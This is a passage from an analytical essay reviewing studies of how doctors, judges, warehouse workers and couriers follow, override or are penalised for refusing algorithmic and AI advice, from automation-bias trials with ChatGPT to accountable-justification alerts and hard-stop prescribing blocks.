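*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of how doctors respond to wrong advice from ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate the output of such systems. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the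 other half.

Doctors offered flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for doctors offered unaltered advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent in the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group looked at the advice, although they did not have to. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the adjusted gap on those cases would be about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the rest.

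However, the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. The gap therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice, and only the first is automation bias. To separate them, researchers need to know what each doctor thought before seeing ChatGPT's answer.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built and tested CORA, a language model that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The table shows what doctors did when CORA's advice could have changed the result.

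| Starting position | Doctor judged at least one source supportive | Doctor judged no source supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor took the advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Doctors who started with the right answer gave it up in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues argue that the doctors did not defer indiscriminately, because a doctor who simply obeyed the machine would almost never have kept the right answer. But when a source seemed to support the wrong advice, doctors gave up the right answer in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent otherwise. The higher figure comes from only 23 cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

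Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was wrong, compared with 79.7 per cent when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5 and 82.3 per cent.

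### Workers who may depart from the algorithm

People in experiments know that researchers are watching them, and they have used the machine for only a few minutes. Workers who use the same algorithm every day can learn where it fails.

In warehouses run by the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm sets which items go in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that these departures increased packing time. They identified two kinds of departure. In an "information deviation", the packer has a better solution because they have information that the algorithm lacks, for example that a padded coat will squash. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or won't follow the instruction exactly, perhaps because the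 items fit only in one awkward arrangement.

Sun and colleagues then wrote a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, according to *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020).

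Packers departed from the advice less often here because the company changed it, and they could refuse it as easily as before. The records might have shown the same fall if a supervisor had threatened packers with dismissal.

Software at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, recommended clearance markdowns, but shop managers could set other prices and sometimes did. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the software in *Believing in Analytics*. The study covered seven clearance campaigns, according to IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023). They describe a lack of trust in such tools as a major obstacle, because it leads people to stick with what they did before.

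Zara's managers followed markdown recommendations more often after the company changed the display, although the calculation behind the recommendations stayed the same. According to a summary by UCLA Anderson Review, the software had to emphasise the goal of higher revenue as well as present the old figures in a new way. Managers may finally have had the information they needed to judge a markdown, or a more persuasive screen may have made them compliant. Either would increase adherence, so the rise doesn't show which happened.

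Researchers have to measure results as well as adherence to find out whether departures from advice help. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) measured both in two field experiments with about 700,000 products at one of Europe's largest online retailers, where staff could intervene in prices set by an algorithm. Some interventions improved the company's results and others harmed them. The researchers could predict which ones would help, and they suggest blocking inefficient interventions while still using the experts' knowledge. That would probably make money, but where an intervention was blocked, staff could no longer ignore the algorithm's price, so it would become an enforced order.

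### A small adjustment

People often won't use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, but it isn't universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Experts gave algorithmic advice less weight and were less accurate as a result.

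*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. They preferred a modifiable algorithm even when the experimenters severely restricted the changes, and the size of the change allowed had little effect on their willingness to use it.

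One could conclude that the adjustment gives people only a feeling of control. But the adjustment is real. Suppose a forecast can be any whole number from 0 to 100, and the algorithm gives 62:

- With no changes allowed, the person has one possible forecast, or 0 bits of empowerment.
- With changes of up to 2 points, there are five, or about 2.3 bits.
- With changes of up to 10 points, there are 21, or about 4.4 bits.
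- With their own forecast, there are 101, or about 6.7 bits.

Being able to adjust an algorithm's forecast by even two points gives people more agency than having no way to change it. But the participants could also have used their own forecasts, so anyone who accepted the two-point version gave up more than 4 bits of agency. They apparently found it almost as attractive as a version that left them far more. This suggests that people wanted some say in the forecast but cared little how much they had.

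An employer who wants staff to hand over a decision could misuse that finding by letting them adjust the result by up to 2 per cent, expecting less resistance. The people in these studies benefited from giving up influence because tight limits stopped them from spoiling a better forecast. Such limits are more harmful when somebody has important private knowledge. A manager who has just heard that a factory burnt down can't account for that by changing its expected output by 2 per cent.

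### Effort, time and reasons

An employer can make people less likely to use their right to ignore advice just by making refusal slightly more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that the figures came from an AI system, but had prepared them themselves and planted errors among them. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.

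People who had to enter the right figure corrected the machine less often because of the extra effort, and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy in this task was no worse, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent for the others. The small advantage disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference either.

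A default, the outcome if a person does nothing, can make advice even harder to ignore. A pricing tool might apply its own price to each product at midnight unless the manager enters another. She is allowed to change every price, but with 300 products and an hour left, she will probably change very few. If the tool instead waited for her approval, doing nothing would leave the old prices in place.

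Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI estimates improved performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert abandoned a correct earlier judgement because of a wrong AI estimate. This didn't happen more often under the time limit, but the experts relied more on the AI system when they had to hurry, and the resulting errors were larger.

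When a machine withholds its reasons, a person can trust or distrust it in general but has little basis for judging a particular recommendation. The evidence on whether giving reasons helps is discouraging. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The dermatologists who saw supportive sources for wrong answers fit that pattern.

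Information about the machine's reliability may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial shows that doctors reason better with a second opinion on ChatGPT's advice, but the traffic light is also advice from machines, and the trial doesn't show what doctors would do if it were wrong.

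### Following advice as a choice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats automation bias as a threat to agency because it discourages people from reasoning and checking, which weakens their ability to act independently. One reply is that people exercise agency when they follow good advice. A doctor who wants the right diagnosis is less likely to find it if she refuses help. Seeing CORA's answers led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones. People also exercise agency when they decide what to trust. A driver who follows her navigation system in an unfamiliar city because it has worked well for her before has a reason for turning left, even though she knows nothing about the street.

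This reply is right about that driver as long as she would stop following the system if it sent her towards a flooded road. Her trust is then a reason of her own, and it changes with what she sees. If she would drive into the water, she is lucky that the system is usually right, but she isn't exercising much judgement.

Experiments with planted errors test for this difference by comparing how people treat right and wrong advice. When the dermatologists saw no supportive source, they took right advice 34 per cent of the time and wrong advice 8 per cent of the time. When they saw one, they took right advice 77 per cent of the time and wrong advice 65 per cent, which is much closer to following advice whether or not it is right. The comparison isn't perfect, because doctors who started with the right answer had better grounds for keeping it.

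When a machine is accurate, ordinary work gives few chances to see whether people still check its advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI assistance for pathologists in which the system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is a good result for patients, but it also means that a pathologist would meet a wrong suggestion about once in 44 readings. In the other 43, a pathologist who checked the suggestion and agreed would give the same answer as one who had stopped checking.

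## Refusals that are recorded, explained or punished

A doctor who dismisses an alert usually hears no more about it. Suppose the hospital's software instead notes in the patient's record that she prescribed the drug against advice. She can still prescribe it with the same number of clicks, but her colleagues can now see that she went against the advice. This kind of non-compliance reporting can change behaviour a lot or hardly at all, depending on what happens between the refusal and its consequences.

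### Five steps from refusal to penalty

A reporting design can have up to five steps. The system detects that a person didn't follow an instruction, records it, prompts them for a reason, shows the record to someone else and applies a consequence. The warehouse handset that sends a worker to aisle 14 could include all five.

Detecting a refusal makes a private choice available to other software. If a handset directs a worker to aisle 14 and the worker scans an item in aisle 9, the handset registers a refusal. But it records only where the scan took place, so a worker who ignored the instruction looks the same in the data as one who found aisle 14 blocked by a spill.

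When refusals are recorded, a manager can count them, compare workers, or notice that everybody avoids aisle 14 on Tuesdays. The record also remains after everyone has forgotten the reason for a refusal, such as a spill, and an entry like "Instruction refused, 10:42" does not supply it.

Asking workers why they refused an instruction lets them report what the scanner missed. Having to explain also takes effort, which mildly discourages refusal. The question fails to get the true reason when the form has no place for it, or when giving it would get the worker into trouble. If a menu offers only "item missing", "wrong item" and "other", many workers will choose "other", which doesn't record why they refused.

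Anyone who is shown the record can judge the refusals in it. This might be a supervisor, a colleague, the engineer who maintains the route software, or the worker herself. Workers who expect someone to read the record may behave differently even if nobody ever does, but the effect may not last if they find out that nobody reads it.

Refusing a machine's instruction can lead to anything from a corrected map to dismissal. The consequence is most likely to be misjudged when it is based on the number of refusals without regard to the reasons for them.

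These steps determine *p*, the probability of a penalty, in the formula for the cost of refusal, *e* + *p* × *F*. Suppose that in one warehouse the handset detects 90 per cent of refusals, a supervisor reads one record in ten, and she rejects half the reasons she reads. This makes *p* = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045, so with a penalty of 200 the expected penalty is 9. In a second warehouse, software reads every record and ignores the reasons, so *p* is 0.9 and the expected penalty is 180. The handset and the official penalty are the same in both warehouses, but the expected penalty for refusing is twenty times as large in the second.

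Suppose the handset also falsely records a refusal in one of every ten tasks that the worker does exactly as instructed. Under the automatic system, a worker who obeys then faces an expected penalty of 0.1 × 200 = 20, so refusing leaves the worker only 160 worse off than obeying. The errors make workers worse off and give them less reason to comply. A box for reasons would help, but only if somebody reads what workers write in it.

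### A justification in the patient's record

Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, yet doctors often prescribe them. A randomised trial tested three ways of changing this in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. It involved 248 clinicians, all of whom received education about the prescribing guidelines, and the interventions ran for 18 months. Practices received none, one, two or all three of them:

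- Suggested alternatives: the records software offered a set of treatments other than antibiotics.
- Accountable justification: the software prompted clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic to type a justification into the patient's record.
- Peer comparison: clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing rates with those of the "top performers", who had the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing.

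Suggested alternatives count as advice here. Accountable justification has the first four steps of a reporting design, with no formal penalty. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked in an earlier pilot. The alert summarised the guideline, asked for a reason and told the doctor that other clinicians would be able to see it. If the doctor left the box empty, the software noted in the record that the doctor had given no justification. If the doctor cancelled the antibiotic, the record showed nothing.

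The trial measured how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for flu, acute bronchitis and nonspecific infections of the nose and throat, conditions for which guidelines advise against them. It compared 14,753 visits before the interventions with 16,959 during them.

| Group | Rate at start | Rate at month 18 | Fall, in points | Fall beyond that of controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
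| Controls (education only) | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 16.0 | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The justification can account for about 7 points of the 18-point fall from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent, because the control group's rate fell by 11 points without any prompts. That is still a large effect for a text box that doctors could leave empty.

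The trial gives good evidence that a visible justification reduces prescribing, but much weaker evidence that it does so better than a suggested alternative. The effect of suggested alternatives was not statistically significant, but its interval only just includes zero, and the estimate of 5.0 points is almost the same as the 5.2 for peer comparison. The estimates for suggestions and justifications differ by 2 points, and their intervals overlap widely.

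The study also doesn't show which part of the justification requirement changed doctors' behaviour. A doctor who has to type a reason loses a few seconds, reads the guideline again and risks looking careless to colleagues. Effort alone can change behaviour, as Beck and colleagues found when people who had to enter a correct figure challenged the machine less often. To separate the effect of effort from the effect of colleagues seeing the reasons, researchers would need a group of doctors who typed reasons that nobody else could see.

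The pilot suggests that being observed matters a good deal, even without the interventions. Persell and colleagues randomly assigned 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic to combinations of the same three interventions. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent across the whole group, and requiring justifications made no detectable difference (odds ratio 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29). The rate also fell among the four clinicians who received no intervention, from 12.3 to 3.4 per cent. Among ten doctors in the same practice who had not joined the study, it fell only from 35.3 to 28.6 per cent.

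Persell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants knew researchers were watching their prescriptions. Being in the study may itself have worked as a reporting design, leaving little for the prompts to add. The evidence is weak because each combination had only three or four clinicians, and clinicians who join a study paying up to $300 a month may differ from those who decline.

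### After the prompts stopped

Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the clinicians in the larger trial for 12 months after the interventions ended. The control group's rate of inappropriate prescribing kept falling, from 14.2 to 11.8 per cent, while the justification group's rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent and the peer comparison group's from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) puts the increases relative to controls at 6.5 percentage points for justification (95 per cent interval 4.2 to 8.8) and 3.9 for peer comparison (1.1 to 6.7).

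The justification group began the year 8.1 points below the controls and ended it 1.6 points below. The peer comparison group began 9.4 points below and ended 5.5 points below. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, only the peer comparison group still differed significantly from the controls at the end.

Why the justification group went back to prescribing more antibiotics matters for the doctors' agency. If the prompt had persuaded them that antibiotics were pointless for a cold, they should have gone on refusing them after it was removed. Most of the group's advantage disappeared within a year, which suggests that many doctors had complied because they were being asked to justify their prescriptions. A more charitable reading is that they agreed with the guideline all along and relied on the prompt to remind them.

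Linder and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect of peer comparison lasted longer. Doctors may not have noticed when the emails stopped, whereas a missing prompt is obvious. The emails may also have led doctors to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity. Debra Goff, a specialist in antibiotic use whom CIDRAP quotes, says more bluntly that doctors are competitive and "public shaming works". But the pilot's emails did not shame doctors publicly, because each one reported a doctor's refusals only to her. It showed her own rate next to a benchmark and told her either that she was a top performer or that she was prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics.

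The effect of peer feedback doesn't always last so well. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits at 29 practices that received an educational session and peer comparison. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2 per cent of visits beforehand, 23.0 per cent during the feedback and 28.9 per cent in the 14 months after it stopped, so nearly half the improvement was lost. These rates include visits where an antibiotic may have been appropriate, so they aren't directly comparable with the trial's.

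### What doctors write when software asks why

Even if the typed reasons don't change the doctor's decision, they could show where the machine's advice is wrong, depending on what doctors write. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, collected the reasons that primary care doctors in Chicago gave in three pilot studies. The alerts concerned opioids, risky drug combinations in older people, and unnecessary tests in older people.

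Doctors typed a reason in 64 per cent of cases and otherwise accepted the default text, which said they had given none. The 560 reasons, from 50 clinicians, averaged 29 characters, about the length of "chronic pain, on opioids for years". Some were shorter, such as "anxiety" or "discussed". A common generic reason was some version of "benefits outweigh risk", which is true of any appropriate prescription and so doesn't explain why a doctor wrote a particular one.

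Three doctors then rated how clinically appropriate each reason was. They judged 29 per cent appropriate, 6 per cent inappropriate and 65 per cent uncertain, and had to discuss 70 per cent of the reasons before agreeing on a rating. They saw only the typed text and not the rest of the patient's record, so "uncertain" means that the reason gave too little information to judge, not that the decision was doubtful. A colleague reading the same reason would have the same difficulty unless she opened the record.

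Some reasons were still useful. One doctor who ordered a prostate test for an older man explained that the patient had bone pain and an earlier high result that nobody had followed up. The alert had advised against a test that was clearly worth ordering. Brown and colleagues point out that the software would have suppressed several such alerts if the relevant diagnosis had been on the patient's problem list. A hospital that reads these reasons can correct the rule or add the missing data so that the next doctor won't see the alert.

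Doctors might also learn to avoid the prompt by choosing a different diagnosis. A doctor who records sinusitis instead of a cold can more easily justify an antibiotic. Persell and colleagues looked for this shift in the pilot and found that the mix of diagnoses hardly changed between the two years. But those doctors risked only mild embarrassment, and people whose income is at stake have more reason to manipulate a record.

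### Judges who had to explain themselves

Bail decisions in Kentucky are a test of what happens when the duty to explain a refusal is very light. After an arrest, a court employee fills in a checklist about the defendant, with questions about earlier failures to appear in court, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant has a verified local address. The answers produce a score that rates the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. The employee phones a judge, usually within a day, and the judge decides on bail in a few minutes, without the defendant on the call.

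In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, explains that a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The recommendation covered 90 per cent of cases. Before the law, judges had released only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail, so the legislature was asking for a large change.

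Judges already received the risk level before June 2011, and it was calculated the same way afterwards. Only the recommendation was new, so its effect can be separated from that of the prediction. Albright used about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 and compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or by about half. Since the starting rate was roughly a third, judges must still have departed from the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered, and they apparently found it easy to give a reason such as "flight risk".

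Albright argues that the recommendation worked by changing whom people would blame. In her model, a judge compares the expected cost to herself of two choices:

- With money bail, the cost is the probability that the defendant stays in jail times the cost of jailing somebody.
- Without money bail, the cost is the probability of misconduct times the blame for having released the defendant.

In an invented example, a judge rates how bad each outcome would be for her, with higher numbers being worse. She rates a defendant staying in jail at 10, and half of those given money bail stay in jail, so money bail averages 5. A particular defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct, and she rates the blame she would face at 40, so releasing him averages 8 and she sets money bail. Then the legislature recommends release, and she can say that she followed the law. If this halves the blame to 20,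 release averages 4 and she lets him go, even though her estimate of his risk has not changed.

The same system can protect a person's judgement or put pressure on it, depending on which option it recommends. A judge who wanted to release low-risk defendants but feared criticism in the newspapers now had more freedom to do what she thought right. A judge who thought a moderate-risk defendant dangerous had slightly less, since she had to speak up to depart from the recommendation. If the legislature had recommended jail instead, the first judge would have had less freedom and the second more.

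The duty to explain began at the same time as the recommendation, so Albright's estimate measures their combined effect. The duty probably contributed little, since saying a few words takes little effort, but her data can't confirm this.

The effect also faded. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the same reform in 2018, found that release without money bail had risen by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept. Unlike the antibiotic prescribers, who went back to their old habits after the prompts stopped, the judges seem to have done so while the recommendation was still in place.

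Other changes may have contributed. Kentucky used the same scoring method only until mid-2013. Criminal Legal News' *risk assessment tools perpetuate inherent biases and prejudices* also mentions changes in the law that gave judges more freedom to ignore recommendations. So the cause may not be simply that judges got used to explaining themselves.

Hardly anyone seems to have read the reasons. Criminal Legal News, which relies on other reporting, claims that nobody oversaw how judges used or rejected the assessments. Albright's study covered 131,000 cases, but its court data don't show what judges and court employees discussed on the phone, so it couldn't compare the reasons with what happened next. Kentucky had built the first three steps of a reporting design but largely left out the last two.

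That omission harmed defendants. Albright found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. A single phone call would not reveal this, because "flight risk" sounds like the same reason in every county. Someone who regularly compared judges' departures from the recommendation could have found the pattern.

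### A refused delivery

Doctors and judges have secure positions and professional standing, which couriers and warehouse staff may lack. The software that manages these workers also records their refusals and requires explanations, and it often punishes the refusals itself.

Imagine a delivery app that offers a rider an order and gives her 30 seconds to accept. She declines because the address is up an unlit staircase where she fell last month. The app records a refusal when she presses the decline button or the 30 seconds run out, without prompting her for a reason. It then recalculates her acceptance rate over her last 100 offers. Riders at 90 per cent or more receive three offers an hour, and the rest receive two. If a rider's rate drops below 70 per cent, the app closes her account.

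Each of her first ten refusals in any 100 offers costs her only the fee for that order, much as the first two warnings carried no penalty for the Danish drivers. At 5 euros an order, the eleventh cuts her pay from 15 euros an hour to 10, a loss of 150 euros in a 30-hour week. She might refuse the eleventh order without considering that loss, especially if the app doesn't display the threshold.

A rider who has lost her priority also gets fewer offers, so each refusal counts against her for longer. A refusal stays in her rate until she has received 100 newer offers, which takes about 33 hours of work at three offers an hour but 50 hours at two. The app has allowed every refusal, and no person has ordered her up the stairs. But she is under more pressure to accept the next delivery up a dark staircase, because another refusal would move her closer to losing her account.

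Deliveroo, the food delivery company, used a system of this kind in Italy. Riders booked their working sessions in advance, and the company scored them on how reliably they turned up and how often they worked at the busiest times. Riders with better scores could book the following week's sessions earlier, when more were available. At the end of 2020 a court in Bologna found the system discriminatory because riders who missed a session through illness or to strike lost standing just like those who stayed away for no good reason. Of the five steps, Deliveroo detected the absence, recorded it and attached a consequence, but did not ask the rider's reason.

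A warehouse system can lead to a worker's dismissal over a refusal that it never recorded as a refusal. Suppose a picker won't lift a heavy box alone and waits six minutes for a colleague. The handset records six minutes without a scan, but not the reason. The software adds these minutes to her other gaps, issues a warning when the total passes a limit, and after the third warning drafts a dismissal letter for a manager to sign.

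The manager makes the final decision, but she is also taking advice from a machine, so her signature is a weaker safeguard than it appears. If she has forty letters to deal with and no note about the box, she has little to go on except the total. If head office also keeps a list of managers who decline to sign, her own refusals are being reported too, and the safest course for her is to sign.

### Who reads the record

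When a rider declines a delivery, the app might record "order declined, 21:14, stairs unlit", and several people could use that record. An engineer might mark the address as unsafe, another rider might bring a torch, and a dispatcher could ring the customer and ask for a light. The rider herself could see in a monthly summary that she declines more orders than she had realised. None of these uses penalises her for refusing, and a couple of them make her next shift better.

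If software uses the same record of a refusal only to lower the worker's rate, the record becomes a threat, even though she can still press "decline". This makes it hard to judge a reporting design from the screen the worker sees.

The reasons people write may also later be read by someone they didn't expect. Brown and colleagues suggest that a hospital might use typed justifications to measure individual doctors' performance, since some doctors persistently give strong reasons and others weak ones. They add that hospitals should avoid adding to doctors' paperwork. The greater danger seems to be that doctors will stop recording their real reasons. A doctor who writes "Pt insistence" is admitting that she ordered a test because the patient demanded it, a reason the three raters judged inappropriate. Once such ratings count towards her appraisal, she will write "risks and benefits discussed",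 and the hospital will no longer find out how often patients talk doctors into tests.

### Exceptions and defensive compliance

The best argument for reporting refusals is that it keeps exceptions possible. A rule that blocked antibiotics for bronchitis would also block them for the rare patient who needs them. Under accountable justification, a doctor can still prescribe them after typing a short explanation. After 18 months, clinicians in that group still prescribed antibiotics at 5.2 per cent of the visits in question. The trial counted all of these prescriptions as inappropriate, so it can't show how many were sensible exceptions.

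Reporting the reasons for a refusal can also expose bad advice. When doctors override an alert without giving a reason, the hospital learns only that they overrode it. The Chicago doctors' reasons, though short, pointed to missing diagnoses and poorly targeted alerts. This benefit depends on somebody treating a refusal as possible evidence against the machine, and it is lost if the system records every refusal as the worker's fault.

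Some people, by contrast, comply defensively, following the machine because it is safer for them, even when they think it is wrong. Albright models this incentive and cites a Milwaukee case that illustrates it. After a man released on low bail killed six people, the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment, a mismatch nobody had been interested in until then.

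Reading records only after a disaster makes refusals look worse than they are. Suppose doctors depart from a machine's advice 1,000 times and 50 of the patients are harmed, but 80 would have been harmed if the doctors had followed the advice. The departures spared 30 patients, but an investigator who reads only the records of harmed patients will see just the 50 cases in which a doctor overruled the machine. Doctors who hear about those investigations will learn to obey. Reviewers could judge refusals more fairly by randomly sampling both departures and cases where the doctor followed the advice, and asking whether each decision was reasonable at the time.

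The antibiotic pilot is somewhat reassuring about harm from excessive caution. Persell and colleagues checked patients who went without an antibiotic and came back within 30 days with a bacterial infection. In eight cases an antibiotic might have helped at the first visit. None of these eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups. But these doctors faced no penalty for prescribing, so the finding can't be applied to places where people lose their jobs for refusing.

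Surveillance is a further objection, even when every reason gets a fair hearing. To detect refusals, a system has to monitor people all the time, including when they comply. A picker whose handset times each gap between scans gives up some privacy on every trip, even if she never refuses anything. Preventing refusals sometimes requires less monitoring. A speed limiter needs only the current speed and the current limit, and can delete both a second later, whereas an insurer's device has to keep a history.

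Designers can reduce some of these drawbacks while still recording refusals. They can delete entries after a short time, show engineers the reasons without names, and withhold any penalty until someone who understands the work has heard the explanation. Each measure also weakens the threat of punishment, so an employer who installed the system to deter refusals will have little interest in them.

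## Orders that the machine enforces

A hospital that doesn't want to read doctors' reasons, or penalise anyone for them, can have its software reject the prescription. The hospital then doesn't need to deter doctors, because they can't order the drug, whatever their reasons.

### How a machine stops someone

Enforcement starts with sensing. The machine has to detect that somebody is about to do what an order forbids, and it can then stop them in one of three ways:

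- **Withholding permission:** prescribing software doesn't pass the order on to the pharmacy.
- **Limiting a control:** a speed limiter lets the driver press the accelerator but gives no more power.
- **Acting by itself:** a fighter jet about to hit the ground rolls upright and climbs.

Withholding permission works only if people need that permission to act. A doctor needs the pharmacy to release a drug, but a warehouse worker can walk to aisle 9 regardless of what the handset shows. All three methods also depend on what the machine can detect. Prescribing software compares a new order with the orders in the patient's record, so it can't block a drug that clashes with tablets the patient brought from home.

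People use the term "hard stop" for quite different designs. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, apply it both to alerts that prevent an action altogether and to alerts that a third party can override. TechTarget's news report on their review, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, begins with a looser definition, under which the user only has to respond before moving on. That definition also covers alerts that accept any response, which are soft stops.

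A complete block on a drug order leaves the doctor no choice within the system. If a pharmacist can lift the block, the doctor can ask for the drug, but the pharmacist decides. An order can also be binding when the machine doesn't enforce it. Airline pilots must obey a collision-avoidance command, but they move the controls themselves, and the equipment can't stop them from doing the opposite.

Software can also limit choice by removing an option. In three studies covered by *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, hospitals took a test or another order off the software's menu. Doctors ordered fewer tests and the hospitals spent less. The software shows no alert, and a new doctor may not know that the laboratory offers the test.

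### A blocked prescription

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) tested a block on orders for this pair with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals.

When a clinician in the blocked group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, the software displayed a window saying it could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past this either by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. In the control group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about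 the risk, as was the hospitals' usual practice.

The same team also tested a softer alert for warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, another pair that can cause bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared a commercial alert that clinicians could ignore with a customized one that they had to answer. The customized alert asked for a specific reason for overriding it, according to the trial's MedPath entry, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*. In both trials, the desired response was for clinicians not to reorder the drug that had triggered the alert.

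| | Block with a phone route | Alert that requires a response |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1,981 | 1,963 |
| Control group | Call from a pharmacist | Passive alert |
| Desired response, tested design | 57.2% (111 of 194 alerts) | 25% (114 of 464) |
| Desired response, controls | 13.5% (20 of 148) | 28% (154 of 560) |
| Adjusted odds ratio for reordering (95% interval) | 0.12 (0.045 to 0.33) | 1.22 (0.69 to 2.16) |

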